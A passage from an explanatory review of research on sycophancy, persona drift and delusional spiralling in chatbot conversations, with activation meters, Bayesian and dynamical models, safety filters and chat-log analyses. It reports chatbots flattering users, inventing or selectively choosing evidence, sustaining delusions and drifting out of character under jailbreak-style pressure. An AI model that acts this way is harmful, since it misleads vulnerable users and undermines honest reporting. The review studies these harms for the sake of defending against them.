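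Karny and colleagues count this as a success because every score moved in the intended direction, but 0.06 is a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn people about flattery. Perhaps the messages didn't make Llama any more sycophantic, or they did and the score didn't reflect it. Independent ratings of the replies would help settle this. Without them, a flat sycophancy line on the display is poor evidence that the chatbot isn't flattering the user.

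A direction's meaning may also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about chakras in which a chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. The direction still worked for general science questions, but it flipped for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that false answers landed on the "true" side. Gemma's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. A truthfulness meter built on that direction would have rated Gemma's wrong answers as true.

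Lampinen and colleagues didn't test sycophancy. They also found weaker flips in a 12-billion-parameter model and little change in one with 4 billion, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama may be less affected than the larger models that most people use.

### The drift display and its trial

The interface that Karny and colleagues built shows the scores beside the chat. A circular chart has one wedge for each trait and another for its opposite, and each wedge grows with its score. Desirable traits are green, potentially harmful ones red and stylistic ones grey. Below the chart, a drift panel plots one trait over the conversation, with a dot for every turn. After each user message, the interface identifies the trait that has changed most, marks the message with a label such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic", and makes the corresponding parts of the display pulse. Clicking an earlier dot brings back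 the chart and the message from that turn.

In the trial, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first without any display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see only a list of the traits, 85 to see a fixed chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 to see the full display. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on all six traits. Their error was the typical distance between these ratings and the model's average scores, with both on a scale from −1 to 1:

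error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

In the first conversation, the error averaged 0.64 for the assistant persona and 0.69 for the role-playing one. In the second, people with either display had smaller errors than people without one (*d* = −0.36, where *d* is the difference between group means in standard deviations). A randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The displays helped mainly in conversations with the role-playing persona, whose scores varied more. People with the full display also had smaller errors than people with the fixed chart (*d* = −0.32), but the full display had no clear advantage when the researchers compared ratings with the model's final scores instead of its average scores.

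People without a display also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but those with one did not. Karny and colleagues suggest that the display reduces overconfidence.

### Were people reading the dial?

The researchers graded people against the same scores that the display had shown to some of them. Anyone who copied the display would have received a good grade, even if the scores were wrong.

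Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just read off the value for one turn. This is a fair answer only for someone who glanced at the chart once, because the drift panel plots the score for every turn and people can easily estimate an average from a row of dots. One of the most accurate participants described watching the chart swing and comparing the percentages throughout the conversation. This person's accuracy may show that they learned a good deal about the chatbot, or only that they learned to read the chart.

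Another participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and chose to ignore the display, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded". They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the trial recorded a large error. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The score may have detected a coldness that isn't apparent in the text, but a misplaced zero point would also make it negative.

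In one case, however, the text and the activations agreed. Someone who saw only the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The score, which this person couldn't see, had averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns. This is only one case, and the researchers chose their cases to illustrate how people used the display.

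A sham display, with scores taken from someone else's conversation, would help separate understanding from copying. If people's ratings followed those scores, they would be copying the display. Researchers could also hide the display, ask people to predict the chatbot's next reply, and have independent raters judge the predictions. The trial shows that people can take in the display and remember it, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand the chatbot better.

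### Conversations that pull a model out of character

A direction can also represent a model's whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three openly available models while they behaved normally and while they played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal behaviour, which gave a direction that points towards the default assistant.

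They then had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns apiece. All three models stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them in character, whereas messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature moved them away. This fits with the effect of emotional appeals on stance, although in that case the user was trying to win an argument.

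A model's position along the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. An embedding of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had taken on the role of a broker who helps with insider trading. It returned to its usual range after a series of ordinary how-to questions, and then refused a request about fake passports half the time.

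Together with the early onset that Ding and colleagues observed, this suggests that the model's character may often follow the subject of the conversation rather than drift gradually. But each message also depends on what came before, and a distressed user may write more desperate messages because of the model's previous replies. Adding the model's previous position as a second predictor would better test whether its earlier behaviour matters.

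Lu and colleagues have experimental evidence that their axis affects behaviour. When they kept the activations from falling below a set level along it, harmful responses to prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability. The axis is less precise as a warning signal. A model's position on it after one reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the model's rate of harmful responses on the next turn. A model playing a demon is about as far from the default assistant as one playing an angel, but is more likely to help with a crime.

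These results come from simulated users and from models that were not among the most capable when the study appeared. The axis may also need recalibrating for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the direction for the assistant character in English with those in other languages, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two directions are the same. The similarity averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little.

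### Readings of the chatbot alone

None of these scores measures what the user believes. In the voice experiment, a sycophancy meter would have given nearly the same reading in almost every conversation, while users' opinions moved in different directions depending on what the chatbot argued. To find out whether drift changes beliefs, researchers would have to vary the drift at random and compare how users' beliefs shift.

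Only the company that runs a closed chatbot could compute and display its activation scores, so users would have to trust what the company displays. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could show less sycophancy than it had measured.

An outside tool could feed the transcript to an open model and read that model's activations, as the probes that locate persuasion do. This may work even though the open model did not take part in the conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes in Gemma whether it had taken part in a conversation or only processed a script from another model. But the open model would have only the transcript, so the tool could not recover anything the closed chatbot computed but left out of its replies, which is the main reason to read activations.

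## Modelling user and chatbot as one dynamical system

Belief ratings describe the user and activation scores describe the chatbot, but the two keep reacting to each other during a conversation. A user who sounds sure may get more agreement from the chatbot, which may make the user surer still. Researchers model the user and the chatbot as a single dynamical system to work out how this feedback develops.

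A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. Suppose the state is a single number *x*, and *x*′ is its value one step later. Under the rule *x*′ = 0.9*x*, a disturbance of 10 falls to 9, then to 8.1, and after 20 steps to about 1.2. Under *x*′ = 1.1*x*, it grows to about 67 in the same time. Under *x*′ = 0.9*x* + 5, the number settles at 50 wherever it starts, because 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. Once researchers have a rule, they can often tell without simulating every possible conversation whether a disturbance will fade, settle or grow.

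Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed a general form for interactions between people and AI systems. It has three states, each with its own rule:

- world′ = *F*(world, AI's action, human's action)
- human′ = *G*(human, AI's action, human's action, what the human observes)
- AI′ = *K*(AI, AI's action, human's action, what the AI observes)

In the investment example, the human state includes how strongly the user believes in risky shares, and the world state includes their bank balance. The chatbot's action is its reply, and the user's action could be a message or a purchase. The AI state could be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far. A program can read that encoding directly, but it has to estimate the human state from what the user does.

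Bajcsy and Fisac do not specify *F*, *G* or *K*. Their formulation shows what a model has to include, but it gives no predictions until someone defines these functions.

### A worked example

Suppose that *u* is how far a user's conviction is above its usual level, and *c* is how far the chatbot's agreement is above its usual level. One step is one exchange, meaning a user message and a reply. The rules are:

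*u*′ = 0.9*u* + 0.15*c*

*c*′ = 0.8*c* + *e* × *u*

The user keeps 90% of any extra conviction from one exchange to the next, and the chatbot's agreement adds to it. The chatbot keeps 80% of its extra agreement and adds more in proportion to the user's conviction, where *e* is the strength of this response. Mehta and colleagues, who estimate such influences from chat logs, call these four influences belief entrenchment (0.9 here), belief reinforcement (0.15), self-consistency maintenance (0.8) and belief mirroring (*e*).

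After a few exchanges, *u* and *c* change by the same factor each time. If that factor is λ, then *u*′ = λ*u* and *c*′ = λ*c*, and the two rules become:

(λ − 0.9)*u* = 0.15*c*

(λ − 0.8)*c* = *e* × *u*

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling *u* and *c* gives:

(λ − 0.9)(λ − 0.8) = 0.15*e*

Conviction grows if λ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. When λ is 1, the left side is (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) = 0.02, and it increases as λ does. Conviction therefore grows when 0.15*e* is more than 0.02, or when *e* is more than about 0.133.

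Here is what happens when something raises the user's conviction by 10 points and the chatbot starts at its usual level:

| Exchange | *u* if *e* = 0.3 | *c* if *e* = 0.3 | *u* if *e* = 0.1 | *c* if *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
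| 10 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

For example, in the second exchange with *e* = 0.3, *u* is 0.9 × 9 + 0.15 × 3 = 8.55 and *c* is 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.1. In the long run, conviction grows by about 7% per exchange when *e* is 0.3 and shrinks by about 2% when *e* is 0.1.

In the first three exchanges, the user's conviction falls in both cases because the chatbot's agreement takes time to build up. Someone watching only the user's ratings would conclude that the disturbance was fading. The runaway case can be detected earlier from the chatbot's agreement, which by the third exchange is three times as high as in the other case.

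Small differences in *e* can also change whether conviction grows or shrinks. Suppose a researcher estimates *e* at 0.12 but the true value is 0.15. The estimate implies that conviction will shrink by 0.7% per exchange, but it will actually grow by 0.8%. After 20 exchanges, *u* would be 5.9 under the estimate and 7.7 under the true value. That gap is far too small to notice in one person's ratings, which can easily move by 20 points for other reasons. After 200 exchanges, *u* would be 1.7 under the estimate and 33 under the true value.

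Errors in the other numbers matter just as much. With *e* = 0.1, conviction fades if the user retains 90% of it from one exchange to the next, but keeps growing if they retain 93%. A meter that reported "stable" or "unstable" would therefore need very precise estimates for the particular user. Without them, it would often have to report "uncertain" instead.

The example also sets no limit on conviction, although a slider stops at 100. Some researchers address this by expressing belief as a probability and deriving the user's updates from the rules of rational inference. Others add a force that becomes stronger as beliefs become more extreme.

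### How a chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain why some people become extremely confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. For example, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

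Their simulated user is unsure whether a statement is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts at 50%. The statement is in fact true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true view and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
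3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply reports one at random and truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The user and the chatbot both know how likely each kind of evidence is if vaccines are safe and if they aren't. The chatbot also sees both pieces of evidence, but it doesn't know whether vaccines are safe and isn't trying to convince anyone. The user sees only the claim in the reply and, in the basic version of the model, assumes that every reply is impartial.

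A claim in favour of safety therefore multiplies the user's odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a claim against divides them by 1.5. To become at least 99% confident in the false view, the user has to hear 12 more claims against safety than for it. This is unlikely with an impartial chatbot, because most of the evidence supports the truth. With a sycophantic one, if a couple of early claims happen to be against safety, the user becomes more likely to voice the false view, and the chatbot then makes more claims in its favour.

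Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident in the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were, because the replies then contain no information about vaccines and the user is equally likely to become certain of either view. A chatbot that made random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level.

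### Why facts and warnings only help in part

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence would reduce spirals. Their factual sycophant reports only true evidence but picks the piece that suits the user better. Spirals were less common than when the chatbot could invent evidence, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased.

When the user voices the false view, a sycophantic chatbot can support it truthfully unless both pieces of evidence favour the true view. Both do 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the user hears a true claim for the false view the other 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report such a claim only 40% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, the evidence the user hears starts to favour the false view on balance once the user is about 71% confident in it.

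Without the limit of 100 rounds, these rules imply that about 0.8% of users would eventually spiral with an impartial chatbot, 15% with one that is always sycophantic but factual, and 50% with one that is always sycophantic and can lie. In this model, restricting a sycophantic chatbot to facts removes most of the risk, but the risk is still many times higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Another remedy is to warn users. The informed user in the simulations knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its claims, but not how often it does so. After every reply, this user updates their beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. Spirals were much rarer among informed users than among users without the warning. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards, the rate of spirals declined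 because the sycophancy became easy to spot. A factual sycophant misled informed users more often than a lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true claims than when it invents false ones.

A user who knows the chatbot's strategy can still be misled, because they know that some replies are biased but not which ones. If they ignored every reply, they would learn nothing from the honest ones, so it is rational to give each reply some weight. An unlucky run of replies will then occasionally lead even a careful user to the wrong conclusion.

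Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen, though. Someone who starts at even odds and has an accurate model of how the evidence reaches them will become 99% confident in a falsehood at most once in 99 cases. The informed user's model is accurate when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible, so their average rate of spiralling can't exceed about 1%. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a small increase would affect many people if a billion use chatbots. But their title overstates the result, because the high rates all come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

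Real people have options that the model leaves out, so they could be more robust than an ideal reasoner, although Chandra and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect them to be. The simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot and can't end the conversation. A real user can ask a friend, or refuse to change their mind, as about half of the people did when GPT-5 argued with them about social media. Ignoring evidence protects users from a chatbot that selects the evidence, even though it isn't ideal reasoning. But some real users do worse than the model's informed user. Chat transcripts show that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

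The level of sycophancy in current products is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70%, based on an earlier study. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that this study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions, but that models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please its user.

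### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths developed a similar theory and tested part of it on people. In their model, the user suggests a hypothesis, the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if it were true, and the user treats those examples as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change, while individual users become increasingly sure of the one they happened to suggest.

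Shifts like these can cancel out in a group average, so a comparison with a control group would also have to include the spread of the ratings.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. They first saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" would learn nothing new from 8-10-12, but would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess was wrong. Five groups had agents with different instructions:

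| How the agent behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary agent found the rule no more often than people whose agent deliberately confirmed their guesses, and the two agents inflated people's confidence by comparable amounts. People who used the agent with a random list found the rule five times as often. More people dropped out of that group than any other, with 16% never giving a final confidence rating. If all of them are counted as failures, about a quarter of the group still found the rule.

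The results support the idea that selected examples can keep people from the truth, whether or not the chatbot flatters them. But the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses, which is the most direct test of the theory, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.143). The experiment also lasted about five minutes and used a puzzle that didn't matter to participants, so it provides little evidence about how delusions develop over weeks.

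### Tipping points and noise

In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) add an opposing force to the feedback loop. They express belief as *H*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a delusional view. At 50% confidence *H* is 0, and it is positive when the user favours the delusion. For a user with no prior leaning, belief changes at the rate:

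*dH*/*dt* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh(*H*)

The first term is the push from the chatbot. Its strength *a* is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards uncertainty, with a strength set by *r*. The function sinh(*H*) is close to *H* when *H* is small, but grows exponentially when *H* is large.

Close to *H* = 0, the rate is therefore about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. A slight leaning fades if *a* is less than 2*r*, but if *a* is more than 2*r*, it grows until the pull equals the push. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the two balance at *H* = 2.18, or about 90% confidence in the delusion. The equation is symmetrical, so there is another resting point at about 10%, and the user reaches the one on the side they started from. Raising *a* past 2*r* replaces one resting point with two, so *a* = 2*r* is a tipping point.

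Ghosh and colleagues then add noise, meaning random variation in the evidence the chatbot provides. Noise can determine which way an undecided user goes. In 50 simulated runs that all started close to *H* = 0, only some users ended up deluded. Based on this, the researchers suggest opening several separate conversations as an undecided user, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and checking whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence. This test is sensible and works whether or not the equation is right.

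Ghosh and colleagues chose the equation and its parameters themselves and did not fit them to any user's beliefs. Several of their conclusions simply follow from those choices:

- The tipping point exists because the push is proportional to *H* and the pull grows faster. If the pull were also proportional to *H*, belief would either fade or grow without limit, and there would be no second resting point.
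- Strong evidence can free a user from the delusion because the researchers subtract its effect from the rate of change. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, a steady push of more than 0.90 towards the truth removes the delusional resting point. The strength of this push doesn't depend on the user's belief, so a user who is deep in a delusion never starts to distrust the source.
- Informed users resist flattery because the researchers define them as people with almost no love of it, which sets *a* close to zero. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, informed users have to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is, and sometimes fail.

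Calling the delusional beliefs "unshakeable" is harder to justify, even within the model. A user with no prior leaning would settle at 99% confidence only if *a* were nearly 11 times the tipping point.

A second model by the same team adds other people. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) places simulated users in a social network where each is drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. A few well-connected "teachers" start out mistaken but learn the truth at a constant speed, and eventually pull everyone else out of the delusion. The researchers derive a formula for how long this takes. For a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of connections multiplied by their learning speed, it is best to have a few teachers who learn very quickly if the teachers start out sufficiently mistaken.

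This advice depends on the model's assumptions that teachers ignore everyone else, that their beliefs keep moving at the same speed without limit, and that other users keep following them however far apart they get. If people stopped listening to someone who had suddenly abandoned the shared view, a slower teacher might do better. The formula mostly matched the researchers' simulations. But the simulations used the same assumptions, so the match confirms only the mathematics, not whether people behave this way. The formula was less accurate on Watts–Strogatz networks, a standard model of networks with many tightly knit groups, which are common in real social networks.

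The chatbot's sycophancy is fixed in all these models, although products may change in response to their users. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy rises with the user's satisfaction, making spirals develop faster. In the worked example above, *e* would then increase during the conversation, so a stable loop could become unstable.

Other researchers apply the same mathematics to whole populations. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human thinking, the quality of training data and the ability of AI models. In its model, the healthy state becomes unstable when people hand over more than a critical share of their thinking. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) models dependence on language models as spreading from person to person, and also finds tipping points. Both models describe society over years, so we can't use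 them to judge whether a particular conversation is close to a threshold.

### Choosing replies by where they lead

A model of the whole loop could also help a chatbot avoid harmful paths. Bajcsy and Fisac borrow a method for this from control engineering. A car speeding towards stopped traffic can reach a point where braking will no longer prevent a crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. They therefore distinguish the failure set, the states where harm has occurred, from the safe set, the states from which the chatbot can still avoid harm whatever the user plausibly does. A safety filter checks each planned reply and replaces it if it would take the conversation out of the safe set.

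In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The filter would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter with an accurate monitor prevents failures, as long as users stay within the range of behaviour the filter allows for. But in the proof, a failure is whatever the AI system infers to be one. They acknowledge that a chatbot may not readily detect psychological harm. If the chatbot can't tell that a user has been misled, the guarantee doesn't cover that harm.

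In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built filters of this kind. They tested them on tasks with a measurable margin of safety, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. In one task, the filter received the correct steering action and only had to put it into words for a simulated driver. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, 53% of trips were safe and successful, compared with 43% using the same small model before training. In one example, the filter stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. It had become safer by becoming more persuasive, which may be fine for avoiding a crash but is awkward in a tool meant to limit influence.

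Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, apply the idea to emotional dependence. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages: using it as a tool, attributing thoughts and feelings to it, adapting to its social role, becoming emotionally attached, and replacing human relationships with it. The last stage counts as harm. The chatbot can choose among five types of reply, ranging from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. It goes through four steps after each message:

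1. A language model checks the message for four cues, such as whether the user treats the chatbot as a social partner.
2. The program updates the probability of each stage. Suppose it gave 70% to the second stage and 30% to the third before the message. If the message contains a cue that is three times as likely in the third stage, the new weights are 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 3, so the third stage rises to 56%.
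3. The program considers plans for the next few replies, and assumes the most protective type of reply after that. It discards any plan with more than a set risk of harm, such as 5%, within eight turns. The plan must pass this test under three different models of how the user might react.
4. It picks the type of reply that begins the most promising set of remaining plans, weighted by how likely they are to remain safe and how useful they are. The chatbot sends the reply, and the process starts again.

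With five types of reply and plans seven replies long, there are 78,125 possible plans, so Picano and Niyato trained a neural network to estimate the weights without evaluating every plan. It picked the same reply as the full calculation in at least 90% of the cases they tested.

They compared this planner with a filter that also remembers the conversation but considers only the next turn. Each faced 600 simulated users for 30 turns. These are the results with a risk limit of 5% and plans seven replies long:

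| | Users harmed, planner | Users harmed, one-turn filter |
|---|---|---|
| Protective replies work well | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Protective replies work less well | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The planner and the filter were about equally helpful, according to the usefulness scores that Picano and Niyato assigned to the types of reply. In the first row, they differ by only two harmed users (one versus three), so planning ahead made no clear difference. Planning ahead did help when protective replies were weaker, because a chatbot that waited until the danger was close could no longer reverse it. The same could plausibly happen in real relationships, but the simulation can't show whether protective replies are strong or weak for real users.

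A meter that showed users only the planner's most likely stage would often mislead them. In the one setting for which Picano and Niyato report its accuracy, with plans only two replies long, that stage was wrong on 44% of turns. An estimate from the latest message alone was wrong on 65%. The planner could still keep users safe because it accounts for every possible stage and errs on the side of caution.

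The simulated users also follow the kind of rule that the planner assumes. Picano and Niyato took some of the rule's numbers from real chat logs, but these correspond only loosely to what the rule describes. For instance, the chance that a user returns to an earlier stage after a neutral reply starts from 1 in 8, because Mehta and colleagues found that one message's influence lasted about eight turns. Loosening an emotional attachment is a different process and could take months. Picano and Niyato found no published estimate for the chance of moving to a more harmful stage after a neutral reply, so they assumed 6% per turn before adjusting for how susceptible the user is.

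## Fitting dynamical models to real conversations

The people who built the models in the previous section mostly chose the numbers themselves. Researchers with access to chat logs can instead estimate how strongly the user and the chatbot affect each other, in four steps:

1. They label every message, for example by whether it endorses a delusion.
2. They assume a latent state for each path of influence, such as the path from chatbot to user. The state rises after each delusional message and then decays.
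3. They search for the strengths and decay rates that make the observed sequence of labels most probable.
4. They remove one path, fit the model again and compare how well the two versions predict the labels.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Mehta and colleagues used logs from 19 people, many of them from a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o, one had used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same people. One of them discussed supposed discoveries in physics with a chatbot and later tried to found a church.

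A language model read each message along with the three before it and labelled whether the message endorsed a delusion. A message counted if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and wasn't joking or telling a story. The model flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. It found about 80% of the endorsements on each side, as judged by the majority of three human readers, but a third of the user messages and a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged were false alarms. The human readers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.53 for user messages and 0.60 for chatbot messages), so a better model could not remove all of this error.

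### The equations

The model predicts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the next message endorses a delusion. There is one equation for each side:

user's log-odds = user's baseline + β(chatbot→user) × *z*(chatbot→user) + β(user→user) × *z*(user→user)

chatbot's log-odds = chatbot's baseline + β(user→chatbot) × *z*(user→chatbot) + β(chatbot→chatbot) × *z*(chatbot→chatbot)

Each *z* is a latent state, and each β converts that state into an effect on the log-odds. The baselines and the βs vary from person to person. Before each new message from the side under influence, the state changes to:

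*z*′ = e^−λ × (*z* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of delusional messages that the influencing side has sent since the last update, and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, the number of turns the influence takes to halve, is ln 2 / λ. All states reset to zero when a new conversation begins.

For the chatbot's influence on the user, Mehta and colleagues estimated λ at 0.86 and the average β at 1.25. Since e^−0.86 is 0.42, a single delusional reply gives *z* = 0.42 at the user's next message, 0.18 at the second and 0.08 at the third. Multiplying by 1.25 gives increases in log-odds of 0.53, 0.22 and 0.09. The odds that the user endorses a delusion are 1.7 times as high in the next message as they would have been without the reply, and 1.1 times as high in the third. If the chatbot sends another delusional reply before the first has worn off, the effects add up.

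### Strong, brief and self-sustaining influence

These are the estimates for all four paths. The two columns of odds follow from the average estimates and show the effect of one delusional message:

| Path | β | Half-life (turns) | Odds, next message | Odds, third message | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
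| Chatbot → user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot → itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |
| User → themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |

Users influence chatbots strongly but briefly. The β of 5.68 exaggerates the difference between users' influence on chatbots and chatbots' influence on users, because the influence decays once before it reaches any message. For a user with average baselines, sending one delusional message raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to 21%. A delusional reply raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%.

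Chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots, but both half-lives are shorter than one turn. These estimates imply a much briefer influence than the eight turns that Picano and Niyato assumed. But the accumulated influence of many messages lasts longer. On the path from chatbot to user, it remained detectably correlated with its earlier level for nine user messages.

Chatbots' average influence on users is higher than users' average influence on chatbots, even though a single user message has a larger total effect than a single chatbot message. Chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so their influence had more chances to accumulate. The confidence intervals for the two averages overlap heavily (0.21 to 0.48 and 0.11 to 0.48), so it is uncertain which is larger.

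The chatbot's influence on itself is clearly the largest over time. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold. Only 3% of user messages showed as much influence from the user's own earlier ones. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users start delusional episodes and chatbots keep them going. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. The advice is sensible even if the estimates are somewhat wrong, because no company can prevent every bad reply.

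### One-way against two-way influence

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the users would have become just as deluded whatever the chatbot wrote, with the chatbot merely echoing them. They removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed labels, fell from −128,699 for the two-way model to −130,193 for the one-way model. A drop that large would be very unlikely if the one-way model were correct (*p* < 0.001).

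With 180,921 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction is highly statistically significant. The gap means that the two-way model gave the actual label a probability about 0.8% higher on average, for example 80.7% instead of 80%. Many messages come from stretches without any delusion, where the two models make similar predictions, so the gain is larger in the rest. But the result doesn't mean that the chatbot's messages make it easy to predict what a user will write.

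The researchers also fitted and compared the models on the same 19 people. Overfitting is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, since the two-way model has only three more parameters. Fitting the model to 18 people and predicting the nineteenth would show whether it works for someone new.

### Measuring both sides of a debate

*Beyond One-Way Influence* measured persuasion more directly, by recording the stances of both sides before and after a debate. The researchers recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. They randomly assigned people to read a statement opposing their view, debate GPT-4o, or debate a version of GPT-4o given their personal details and opinions. They instructed both chatbots to start on the opposite side from the user. Debates lasted at least ten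 minutes.

Afterwards, people rated the topic again, and the researchers had the chatbot rate it too, given the conversation so far. These are the average changes on a five-point scale, ignoring direction:

| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The gap between user and chatbot roughly halved in both debate groups, from 3.46 to 1.71 points with the standard chatbot and from 3.54 to 1.65 with the personalised one. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides moved closer without swapping positions, and the chatbot moved more than the user. People underestimated how much the gap closed. Relative to the control group, it closed by 44% of the length of the scale with the standard chatbot, but by only 29% according to people's own impressions.

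The chatbot's position clearly changed, but the reason is less certain. The researchers had started it near one end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the user's position. A chatbot might also give a milder rating after any long debate because the transcript contains arguments for both sides. An equally long debate with someone who argues weakly would show how much of the change came from the user's persuasion.

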